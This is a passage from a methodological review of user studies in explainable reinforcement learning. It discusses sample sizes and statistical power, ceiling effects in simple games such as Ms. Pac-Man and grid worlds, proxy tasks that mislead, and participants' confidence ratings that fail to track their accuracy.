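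The paper also reports 40.2% correct with the graph for RRL-MF, one of the three safety mechanisms, but this looks like a misprint. The three mechanisms have to average 73.7%, and the other two are at 80% and 73.3%, so the figure for RRL-MF should be about 67.8%. Anyone who took 40.2% at face value would conclude that the graph failed badly for this agent.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested 50 people, all in a single condition. Participants received game states from *Ms. Pac-Man* and a decision tree that imitates the agent, and worked out which action the tree would choose. They did this four times and then rated their trust in the tree. Without a comparison group, the study can show how well people follow this tree, but not that it helped them understand the agent better than something else would have.

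The table shows the smallest effect each design can detect with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

| Study | People | Design | Smallest detectable d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues (StarCraft II) | 120 | Four groups of 30 | 0.74 |
| Shefin and colleagues | 270 | Nine groups of 30 | 0.74 between two groups, 0.42 between two types of explanation |
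| Singh and colleagues | 70 | Groups of 37 and 33 | 0.68 |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | 38 | Groups of 14, 14 and 10 | 0.97 for explanations against none, 1.21 for text against audio |
| Qian and colleagues | 50 | One group | No comparison |
| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | 20 | Everyone in both conditions | 0.66* |
| Boggess and colleagues, explanations | 21 | Everyone in both conditions | 0.64* |
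| Zhang and colleagues (CausalXRL) | 8 | Everyone in both conditions | 1.15* |

*In these designs, d is the average difference between each person's two scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures.

None of the comparisons between single groups in these eight studies could reliably detect a medium effect, though eight studies are too few to describe the whole field. With 30 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an explanation that leads 50% of people to the right answer and one that leads about 83% to it. Few changes to an explanation are likely to make that much difference, especially compared with another reasonable explanation. A study with larger groups can detect smaller improvements, and for many XRL teams the easiest way to get larger groups is to test fewer conditions.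 With the same 270 people, Shefin and colleagues could have compared three types of explanation for one agent, with 90 people in each group.

### What a handful of people can show

Very small studies can still answer questions that do not depend on averages. Before their main experiment, Fernandes and Sardinha ran a pilot with eight graduate students in which the agent announced its current subtask at every time step. The students could not keep up with the messages and focused on the game instead, and the manager's frequent changes of subtask confused them. These problems showed that the design was unusable without any need for a significance test. The team then limited announcements to moments when they might help, such as when the player was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between them.

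Small groups are good at finding common problems but often miss rarer ones. If a problem affects a share q of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With eight participants, that chance is 94% for a problem that affects 30% of users, but only 34% for one that affects 5%.

Small samples are much worse at showing that an explanation is fine. If none of eight participants has trouble, up to 31% of users could still have trouble, at 95% confidence. With three participants, like the experts who tried the DQNViz tool, the figure is 63%. These calculations assume that the participants are typical users, which colleagues and people who helped build the tool are not.

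Participants' comments can also point to causes that scores don't show. One person in the text group noticed in the last two sessions that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, and began to watch what it did instead of reading its plans. Researchers can check for this fault in the explanations without recruiting anyone, by counting in the game records how often the agent finished the subtask it had announced. Another participant did not notice the messages until the last session because he was looking at the middle of the screen. Some people may hardly have read the text, which could explain why it had less effect on the bond than speech.

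## Simple game environments

XRL user studies usually take place in small games, which can hide or exaggerate the benefit of an explanation. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of that benefit more precise, but the estimate still applies only to the agent and environment those people saw.

### What researchers use and why

Many of the games are grid worlds, where an agent moves from tile to tile on a map. Singh and colleagues built their coffee kitchen on a grid of 15 × 15 tiles, and Boggess and colleagues tested explanations on a search-and-rescue map with four agents and four tasks. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava, and then judged its updated policy. The agent had four actions and at most 70 steps to finish.

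Other studies use well-known games. Madumal and colleagues used StarCraft II, and Fernandes and Sardinha used Overcooked. The ReShap study, *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) all used Ms. Pac-Man. The automatic benchmark by Xiong and colleagues also uses well-known games, such as Pong, Flappy Bird and Cart Pole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart.

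Researchers often choose small games so that participants can focus on the agent instead of the rules. Shefin and colleagues picked Navigation 2, in which an agent steers past obstacles to a goal, because they thought it was complex enough to raise safety problems but simple enough that learning it would not distract people. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) used a 20 × 20 maze and had participants memorise a simple rule for moving through it, so that explanations could contrast the agent with that rule. Halfway through the study, 98% applied the rule correctly to a test question. In a complicated game, the researchers could not have been as sure that participants understood the rule.

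### When the game is too easy

If most people can predict an agent without help, an explanation has little room to improve their scores. Researchers call this a *ceiling effect*.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a study in which 81 people predicted whether an agent on a small grid would go up or down on its way to a green square. Participants did not know which type of object on the map was dangerous. In the first of three rounds, the program picked the dangerous object after each person had answered, so that everyone got it wrong and had something to learn. Only the last two rounds counted. After each round, everyone saw the correct answer, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. One type of explanation was a sentence saying, for example, that going down would lead past dangerous blue obstacles and that going up felt safer.

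| What participants saw | People* | Round 2 correct | Round 3 correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about danger and the goal | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average expected reward of each path | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heat map of expected reward | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |

*Worked out from the percentages.

People shown the sentence did significantly better than people shown only the correct answer, but not significantly better than people shown either of the other two explanations. Groups of this size could hardly have shown such a difference in a single round. The group that saw the average rewards got 17 of 21 answers right in each round, so even if all 21 people shown the sentence had been right, an exact test for small samples would have given p = 0.11.

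Questions with only two possible answers also make real gains harder to detect, because people who guess are right half the time. If a share k of participants know the answer and the rest guess among m options, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/m. An explanation that raises k from 20% to 50% raises the score from 60% to 75% with two options, and from 25% to 53% with sixteen. To detect the gain on one question with 80% power, a study needs about 150 people per group with two options and about 45 with sixteen. Singh and colleagues had participants pick one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a guess had a 1-in-16 chance of being correct.

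Participants can also do well for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. In a study by Shefin and colleagues, the actions in the explanation graph matched the agent's actions 63% of the time when nobody interfered with the agent, but only 32% to 34% of the time for the three agents with safety mechanisms. Yet people who saw these graphs answered 77% of the questions about the safe agents correctly. They had also watched videos in which the agent failed under attack and then succeeded with a safety mechanism, and one of the three questions was whether the agent would succeed. The videos and some common sense may have been enough to answer correctly, but the study had no group without explanations to check this.

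### When the game flatters the explanation

In the up-or-down study, the sentence gave participants the one piece of information they were missing, which object was dangerous. The same paper covers Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent has to gather wood, build a table and make a series of tools to reach a diamond. The team tracked 15 kinds of influence on the agent's choices in Crafter, compared with two on the small grid.

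They also changed the method for Crafter. An explanation on the small grid compares two whole paths, while one in Crafter covers only the steps around the decision and names the strongest influences there. The paper reports automatic checks of the Crafter version but no results with people. In one check, the combined influences matched the agent's own estimates of future reward with an average error of 3.1% over nine runs. The team therefore measured the gain from 55% to 86% with a form of the explanation that it did not use in Crafter.

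Boggess and colleagues similarly did not test people in their harder environment. On a small search-and-rescue map, participants did much better with the new explanations than with the old ones. The team also ran the method without participants in a simulated warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks. There, its answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions that might matter and none that definitely did. It is hard to see how anyone could use that answer. Madumal and colleagues also tested people in the easier environment. Their causal model was far more accurate for the StarCraft II agent than for the walking robot, which they did not show to participants.

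Results may also fail to carry over because the episodes are short. On the small grid, knowing whether the agent will go up or down is nearly the same as knowing its plan. In Crafter, the agent may collect wood to make a tool much later. An explanation of the next step would look complete on the grid but leave out most of the agent's reason in Crafter.

### What people already know, and what the agent does

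Many people know that Pac-Man should eat pills and avoid ghosts. If the agent plays this way, they can predict its actions without an explanation. If it has other goals, their knowledge misleads them, so their mistakes may depend on the goal researchers gave it. For example, one of Septon and colleagues' agents earned 200 points for the first blue ghost it ate after a power pill and lost only 0.1 for dying. Someone who assumed its goal was to stay alive would misread much of what it did.

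Researchers can reduce this problem with unfamiliar settings or strange goals. Singh and colleagues invented recipes with ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on knowing how to make coffee. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people to pick the agent's goal from a list that includes some that seem irrational, such as dying as soon as possible. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues left Pac-Man out of the user study in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) because they expected people to have more preconceptions about it. They used a random grid world and an HIV treatment simulator instead, and disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the test results.

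Using unfamiliar quantities makes for a cleaner experiment, but it removes the knowledge a real user would bring. A doctor would judge an explanation of a drug choice partly by what she knows about the drug. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to find a pattern in the quantities, which is a different task.

The agent can also limit what an explanation achieves. If a weakly trained agent changes its plan at every step, an accurate explanation will change just as often, and people will have no consistent strategy to learn. The Overcooked agent had this problem to some extent, since it kept announcing subtasks and then dropping them. A hand-written agent, like the one in Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft study, raises a different doubt, because a neural network may not behave as neatly.

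Singh and colleagues deliberately trained a brittle agent. It never saw objects moved, blocked or removed during training, so when the researchers made these changes in the test, they knew why it failed. Every question therefore had one correct answer. But an agent trained under more varied conditions may fail for several reasons at once, and explanations may help people much less in that case.

### The same explanation in two environments

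Testing an explanation in more than one environment is the most direct way to find out whether the environment matters. *State2Explanation* (2023), by Das and colleagues, tested explanations in Lunar Lander and Connect 4, in which players drop tokens into columns to get four in a row. Participants played two practice games and three scored games, then watched a well-trained agent play, with or without explanations, and played three more scored games. The researchers measured how much each person's average reward per move improved.

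The explanations gave reasons for each move. In Connect 4, the reasons might be that a move takes control of the centre and makes three in a row. In Lunar Lander, a single engine burst might have four reasons, such as slowing the craft and reducing its tilt, and many of them would apply again at the next step. The team therefore added a version for Lunar Lander that kept only the reasons that mattered at that moment and merged repeated steps into one instruction.

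In Connect 4, with 75 participants in five conditions, plain explanations led to significantly more improvement than no explanation (t = 3.08). In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants in seven conditions, filtered and merged explanations led to more improvement than either no explanation (t = 3.15) or plain explanations (t = 3.19). The last two t values are almost the same, so people with plain explanations must have improved about as much as people with none.

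If each condition had 15 people, the gain from plain explanations was about 1.1 standard deviations in Connect 4 and about zero in Lunar Lander. The difference between these gains has a standard error of about 0.5, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.03. This is a rough calculation from small groups, and the gain in Connect 4 is probably an overestimate. Still, it is better evidence that the gains differ than the usual comparison of one significant and one non-significant result. Researchers who tested only Connect 4 would have recommended an explanation that did not help Lunar Lander players.

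The study does not show which feature of the games caused the difference. Lunar Lander is faster, has continuous physics and gives people less time to think. Das and colleagues conclude that players of such games need both the filtering and the merging, but they report no significant advantage of the combined version over either one alone. With 15 people per group, the study would probably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or larger.

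Septon and colleagues trained agents with different priorities in a simulated motorway and *Ms. Pac-Man*, then asked people to identify those priorities. Participants saw either moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or states the agent often met, with or without reward decomposition. Reward decomposition helped people identify the priorities more than HIGHLIGHTS did. In their summary of the results, the team names only Pac-Man as an environment where HIGHLIGHTS helped.

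One possible reason for the difference in results is that revealing moments in Pac-Man, such as a chance to chase a blue ghost, are rare, and ordinary moments show little about the agent's preferences. But the method also differed. HIGHLIGHTS ranked moments in its usual way in the motorway game, while in Pac-Man it used the gap between the best and second-best actions and left out moments that looked alike. The difference could therefore come from the game, the method or both.

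Lage and colleagues studied why a policy summary might suit one environment and not another. After seeing examples of an agent's behaviour, a person might predict its other actions by working out its goal, or by assuming it will do what it did in the most similar example. In computer simulations, working out the goal was more accurate in the random grid world, and copying the most similar example was more accurate in the HIV simulator. A summary chosen for one approach usually worked worse for the other. Their study with 147 people suggested that people switch approaches depending on the context, and that matching the summary to the approach helps in some cases. Examples that teach people well about an agent on a grid may therefore not work as well for a medical system.

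### Closer to real use

The motorway environment in Septon and colleagues' study is simpler than real driving. Its agent chooses among five actions and earns rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-most lane. The self-driving study in Wells and Bednarz's review was closer to what a passenger might ask about, because it dealt with the car's route. In medicine, the disguised HIV simulator has realistic dynamics but was not tested with doctors. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, finds that many explanation methods are still built for artificial environments and that few suit noisy clinical data. It recommends interfaces that involve clinicians, and tests of how explanations affect their mental effort and confidence.

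In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) observe that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. They tried four methods on an agent that moves bicycles between stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The simulation has only five stations, but the agent's state has 38 features, and the agent chooses where to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move.

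One of the four methods was GANterfactual-RL, which Huber and colleagues developed for images and tested with people on Pac-Man. In the bicycle simulation, only 82% of its altered states were plausible, compared with 100% for the other methods. The rest broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it could hold. The other methods took between 35 and 191 seconds to produce each explanation. Participants wouldn't notice this delay in a study that prepares its explanations in advance, but someone running a bike scheme would. Gajcin and colleagues tested the methods by computer, so it is still unknown whether the explanations help an operator.

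### The case for simple games, and for shared harder ones

Simple games are useful for a first test because they are cheap and let researchers change one thing and see what happens. The 81 people in the up-or-down study each took about ten minutes and earned $3.75, or about $300 in total. The standard collection of Atari games is difficult to alter in this way, so *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt three of them with adjustable settings. If the explanation for an agent's turn is that it was reacting to a ghost, a researcher can remove the ghost and check whether the agent still turns.

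Another advantage is that researchers can know the right answer, although finding it takes work. When Septon and colleagues gave every type of reward its normal weight, the Pac-Man agent concentrated on ordinary pills, which are worth the least, because the maze is full of them. The team had to watch the agents' play and Q-values over several full games to establish what each agent preferred. Huber and colleagues used average score and survival time as the correct answers when people compared agents. Two of their agents had very different scores, 2,036 and 1,488, but similar survival times, 708 and 696 steps, so a participant who thought they survived equally long would have been nearly right.

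These advantages justify starting with a simple game, but not using only simple games. Milani and colleagues want shared benchmarks with standard environments and measures, known right answers where possible, and tests with people. In one version, teams could submit any type of explanation for a given task and would compete on measures such as how well users predict the system's behavior. At the time, they knew of only one benchmark with a sound procedure for human evaluation, and it was for a different problem, learning from goals that are hard to write down as rewards. XRL-Bench has since provided shared games and measures, but it does not include tests with people.

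A harder benchmark would cost more, because participants would need longer to learn it and some would give up. Supplying trained agents, test questions and results from people who saw no explanation would offset some of that cost, since each team would not have to produce its own. Given what happened in Lunar Lander, the benchmark should include at least one slow game and one fast one, and teams should have to use the same explanation in both.

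## Tasks and ratings that stand in for real use

People want explanations to help them find faults in an agent, decide when to overrule it, or work alongside it. Researchers usually measure something easier. They give participants a *proxy task* that stands in for the real one, such as predicting the agent's next move, or ask them to rate how satisfied they feel. These measures are useful only if they favour the same explanations as real use would, and in several studies that checked, they did not.

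### From the intended use to the score

Suppose the developer of the villager game suspects that the soldier sometimes abandons the villager. An explanation helps her if she finds the fault faster or more often than she would without it. To test this, researchers have to choose a task, score the participants' answers and draw a conclusion about developers. Each step can introduce a mismatch between the study and her problem.

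A study may ask participants to predict where a soldier in a game will go next, but a developer looking for a fault in the agent does not need to predict this, because she can run the game and watch. Participants may also score well by using common sense rather than the explanation, as may have happened in Shefin and colleagues' study. If researchers only ask whether the explanation was clear, a participant can say yes and still miss the fault.

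Most studies also don't test explanations under divided attention. A person who supervises a robot has to notice that it is about to make a mistake while she is busy with her own work, but study participants usually have little to do except look at the explanation.

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure *actionability*, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect what people do. They list measures for debugging an agent and for working in a team with it.

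| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict the agent's next action or next few actions | Easy to guess if there are few actions, hard to set up if there are many |
| Goal | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Say what the agent is trying to do over the next few steps | Nobody agrees on how to define the right answer |
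| Counterfactual | Choose or make a change to the state that would alter the action | The smallest such change takes a lot of computing to verify |
| Team score | Complete a task with the agent | People can do well without an explanation |
| Conflict | Play with the agent while researchers count how often the two get in each other's way | Hard to measure |
| Time | Answer a question or finish a task | Very noisy, and faster is not always better |

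Several of these measures also fail if the explanation contains the answer. A counterfactual explanation usually shows a change that would alter the action, so a participant who has to find such a change can copy it. Reward decomposition also reveals the next action, though less obviously. In the soldier's bar chart, the bars add up to −3.05 for attacking and 0.81 for going north. Anyone who knows that the agent picks the higher total can predict the move without understanding the game.

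Researchers can take the explanation away before the test, as Madumal and colleagues did, or exclude explanations that state the answer, though this also excludes some that people might want. An engineer who reads "the soldier goes north because the villager is in danger" loses nothing by learning the action along with the reason. Gyevnar and Towers point out that asking participants to predict sub-goals avoids this problem, because an explanation can name the next action and the final goal without revealing that the soldier is heading for the nearest bridge. However, researchers may have to label the states by hand, and two of them could disagree about whether he is heading for the bridge or for the skeleton beyond it.

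Each measure also suits some kinds of explanation better than others. Small decision trees have an advantage on counterfactual questions because people can run an altered state through them in their heads. Questions about the agent's goals favour explanations that look far ahead. If a benchmark used only one measure, the choice of measure would therefore partly determine which kind of explanation scores best.

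The team measures are closer to real use but harder to interpret. A good player may score well with any teammate. Researchers have to decide what counts as a conflict, such as blocking someone's path or starting a job that a teammate has already begun. A quick answer may mean that the explanation was easy to understand or that the participant did not read it.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

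*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of whether a proxy task gives the same results as the real one, though it did not involve reinforcement learning. It used a simulated AI that judged from photos whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. The AI was right 75% of the time.

Researchers tested two kinds of explanation. The first showed four photos of plates with known fat content that the AI had classed as similar. The second listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Both made the AI's mistakes visible. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a careful viewer could see that the example plates did not match.

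In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the plates themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations answered 12 questions with each kind of explanation, and the AI was wrong on three of every 12.

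| Task | Measure | Example plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| | Correct when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Deciding with the AI | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
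| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the example plates, while people who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient list. All four differences were significant or borderline. The reversal is also unlikely to be chance, since directly comparing the 62% and the 37% gives a p-value below 0.001.

The proxy task did not reveal the most important difference between the explanations. Participants predicted the AI's answers equally well with both, but those who made the decisions themselves caught more of its mistakes with the example plates (p = 0.01). This difference barely showed in overall accuracy either, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Calculated from the figures in the table, overall accuracy was about 74% with the example plates and 73% with the ingredient list.

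The ratings would also have misled a designer choosing between the explanations. In the real task, 68% of participants said the ingredient list was more helpful, although it left them worse at noticing when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the results to mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, and participants in the proxy task found the ingredient list more demanding. People who make their own decisions can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did this with the ingredient list, and that some thought the AI more competent because its explanation took more thought. This account is a guess, because they did not ask about mental effort in the real task.

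A third study gives it some support. Eleven people did the real task in a laboratory while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the example plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. They were also mostly graduate students rather than online workers, which could equally explain the difference.

The two online experiments differ in more than the task. Only the people in the proxy task knew the true fat content, and the explanations in the real task included the recommendation, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the preferences. Still, the results of the proxy task were clearly wrong about which explanations people preferred in the real task.

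Accuracy in the real task was 74% with explanations and 68% without, but the evidence that explanations helped is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests. That p-value assumes all 2,016 answers were independent, although they came from 84 people. A correlation of just 0.02 between one person's answers would push it above 0.05. Accepting every AI recommendation would have scored 75%, so people with explanations did no better than the AI alone.

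Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report that the main results held, but they give no figures. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. The work therefore shows that a proxy task can mislead, but not how often.

### Is prediction at least a minimum requirement?

One defence of the prediction task is that it sets a minimum standard for explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations to predict an AI's decisions in 20 trials where neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition could help. The paper acknowledges that good predictions do not necessarily make a person and an AI a better team, but argues that explanations that do not help people predict the AI even in such a controlled test are unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

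The nutrition experiments cast some doubt on this. When the AI's explanation was wrong, people predicted its answer correctly only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. People who saw its wrong recommendations next to the example plates only had to notice the mistake, and they gave the right answer 63% of the time.

Whether people need to predict a reinforcement learning agent's actions depends on how the agent is used. If it only gives advice, a person can reject a bad suggestion after seeing it. If it acts on its own, its supervisor has to intervene before a bad action, and so needs to predict it. But she only needs to predict the few actions that would do harm, and a test on randomly chosen moments of a game may include none of them.

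### Tests closer to real use

The closest parallel in XRL to the nutrition experiments is Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man study in *GANterfactual-RL*, which gave the same people an understanding test and a practical choice. For the test, participants saw five important moments from each of three agents and picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Some also saw counterfactual images, made with either an older method or the paper's new one. For the choice, participants compared pairs of agents and decided which should play for them to score more points and which to survive longer.

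The new counterfactual images raised the average understanding score from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3 (p = 0.001), but they did not help people choose the right agent. One possible reason is that the images lacked the information needed for that choice, since people can know that ghosts influence an agent's decisions without knowing how well it avoids them. Another is that the choice score came from only five questions with two options each, so luck could have affected it a lot.

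Participants who saw the new images understood the agents better than the control group but were less satisfied with their explanations. The control group rated what it saw at 3.77 out of 5 on the first task. Huber and colleagues had predicted that the new images would be more satisfying, and their one-sided test of that prediction gave p = 0.996. A one-sided test for lower satisfaction would have given about 0.004.

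Huber and colleagues excluded participants who had not looked at any of the counterfactual images, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. This removed seven of the 30 people given the new images and none of the 30 in the control group. The exclusions make sense for testing what the images can teach, but in real use an engineer could ignore them, and the study left out that possibility.

Other teams have tested fault-finding directly. *ACTER* (2024) is a method that shows how a different sequence of actions would have prevented a failure. In its user study, participants saw a simulated car crash on a motorway, with either ACTER's explanations or explanations that suggested no alternative action. Non-experts who saw ACTER's explanations were no better at diagnosing or correcting the failures than those who saw the others. According to the paper, participants had to reason about long chains of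 events and connect several states and actions to the crash. Debugging an agent requires the same reasoning, so this result is better evidence about usefulness than a test on single moves would be.

Many researchers plant the agent's fault themselves, so they know the right answer. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), non-experts had to pick which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students looked for the event that made a simulated driver switch to a different policy, such as trying to hit other cars.

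The result then depends on which fault the researchers choose. The flawed Space Invaders agent could not see its own laser cannon, and Huber and colleagues object that participants can find such an agent just by looking for an object it ignores. In their own study, they gave Pac-Man agents different rewards, so that participants had to work out each agent's strategy. Participants in all these studies also know that something is wrong or different, while a developer checking an agent before release does not know whether it has a fault.

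*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) mixes strong and weak measures in a single study. To test whether its system helps developers spot abnormal behaviour, the team overrode the agent's choice at ten time steps in each task and asked participants to report anything unexpected. For the system's other two purposes, finding an agent's limitations and supporting end users, participants rated statements such as "I know in which situations the RL agent would work or not work". The team could have tested that claim by showing participants new situations and asking whether the agent would succeed.

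*Assessing Policy Updates* comes closer to a real decision about when to rely on an agent. Participants corrected an agent's moves over five rounds. In each round, the program proposed an updated policy, and most participants could accept or reject it after watching the old and new versions side by side. The correct choice was the version with the better average score on 18 boards, so a win on a single board did not show which version was better. Participants judged the updates better when the demonstrations used the board where the two versions differed most, especially when an update had made the agent worse.

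At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round for a bonus that depended on the score. This measures trust by what people do when money is at stake. The measure is imperfect because someone who distrusts the agent may still let it play if she is a poor player herself.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used goal prediction as an experimental task. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned a point for each dot it ate, another earned a point for each energy pill and each blue ghost, and a third earned half a point for every time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for every time step it stayed alive, which taught it to die quickly. They included this agent to see whether people can recognise a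 goal that looks irrational.

One study recruited 100 people in Britain and North America through the website Prolific and paid each £5 for a survey that took a median of 14 minutes. Each participant used four kinds of explanation, in random order, and answered four questions with each. Each question showed one moment of a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and the participant picked one of four goals, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

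After each set of questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were, how easily they had identified the goals, and how well they had understood the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps, as text and a chart | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
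| The next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The clips were the only explanation that worked for every goal. If 100 people guessed on four questions each, about 68 would get at least one right and about 5 would get three or more right. With saliency maps, the numbers were 67 and 5, no better than guessing. They were 72 and 8 when the explanation gave the next action in words, and 91 and 44 with the clips.

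The averages hide large differences between goals, and shortcuts and guessing habits explain much of the variation. With the reward forecast, people recognised the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. To tell the other goals apart, they had to know how often each agent could expect a reward and how large it would be.

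When people were shown the agent's next action in words, they correctly identified the goal of the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but averaged about 23% on the other agents. They also chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, though it was correct for only 100. Random guesses that included "survive" that often would be right about this agent 36% of the time, so overuse of that answer accounts for about half of the improvement over the 25% expected by chance. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

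When people used saliency maps to identify an agent's goal, their most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For the agent whose goal was to die, it was "eat dots". Towers and colleagues argue that a saliency map can work only if the objects people think matter for a goal are the same ones the network relies on. A person who sees a highlighted ghost may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat the ghost, when its goal is to run into the ghost and die.

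Even with the clips, participants confused agents whose goals produced similar play. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunts pills and ghosts 46 times and identified it correctly 41 times. The dot-eating agent presumably eats energy pills too as it clears the maze.

These results support explanations that look ahead, but the measure favours them, and the best one is a video of the agent playing, so people may simply learn the agent's goal by watching it. Goal identification is also a proxy task. A developer usually knows which reward she set and needs to find out whether the agent learned to do something else, without a list of four possibilities to choose from.

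Towers and colleagues report that some participants in their study said they were confused by the task or the explanations, and they would spend more time on the descriptions. Four questions per explanation make the results sensitive to single mistakes, so they would ask five or six, or test three explanations with ten to twelve questions each. They would also add attention checks, since the survey tested comprehension only at the start and before each explanation. Finally, they note that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly, which makes explanations of their behaviour harder to interpret.

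Inattention and confusion push scores towards 25%, so they may have made the weaker explanations look worse than they are. They cannot fully explain the low scores, because the same people got 53% right with the clips in the same session.

### Confidence that does not track accuracy

Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study also rated their confidence in every answer. The table gives the share of correct answers at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

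| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
| Next action in words | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

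With the clips, participants' more confident answers were more often right, excluding the five "very unconfident" answers. For the other explanations, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers on saliency maps, but only 24% of those were right.

Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell as confidence rose when the explanation gave the next action in words. But accuracy looks flat across the three middle confidence levels, which cover 343 of the 400 answers and all lie between 28% and 30%. The high value at the lowest confidence level comes from only nine answers, five of them correct.

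The clips got the highest overall ratings and were the best explanation, but the ratings put the next two explanations in the wrong order. People said they understood the explanation that stated the next action in words almost as well as the clips (3.50 against 3.56), although they were right about half as often with it. They gave the reward forecast the lowest marks on all three questions, although it came second in accuracy.

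Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot show whether an explanation works, and say that Huber and colleagues and Septon and colleagues also found poor performance with high confidence. Huber and colleagues' study, *GANterfactual-RL*, does not quite fit that pattern, because people did better with the counterfactual images but liked them less. Ratings overstated performance in Septon and colleagues' study and understated it in *GANterfactual-RL*, so researchers cannot correct for the problem by lowering every rating.

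Ratings may also miss false explanations. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) used a language model to describe an agent's behaviour and had people choose the more helpful of two explanations. Their preferences did not differ significantly between explanations that contained invented details and those that did not. Participants who don't know how the agent works have no obvious way to notice invented details, though a null result is only weak evidence that they miss them. Placebic explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information, can also satisfy people as much as real ones.

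Some evidence suggests that ratings can track performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several explanation methods and built a composite rating scale from three groups of questions, which its team interpreted as transparency, usability and how well people felt they could simulate the system. The scale correlated with both performance and trust. Answers within each group were consistent, with reliability scores of 0.81 to 0.83 out of 1. But the team found the three groups by analysing the answers after the experiment, so the scale needs testing on new participants before anyone uses it in place of a performance measure.

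### A trust rating with nothing to track

Recent XRL studies still rely on prediction tasks and ratings. Zhang and colleagues had participants rate whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves, although a researcher can test this by having them predict the moves. The ReShap study by Qian and colleagues combines a prediction task with a trust rating, and both differ greatly from real use.

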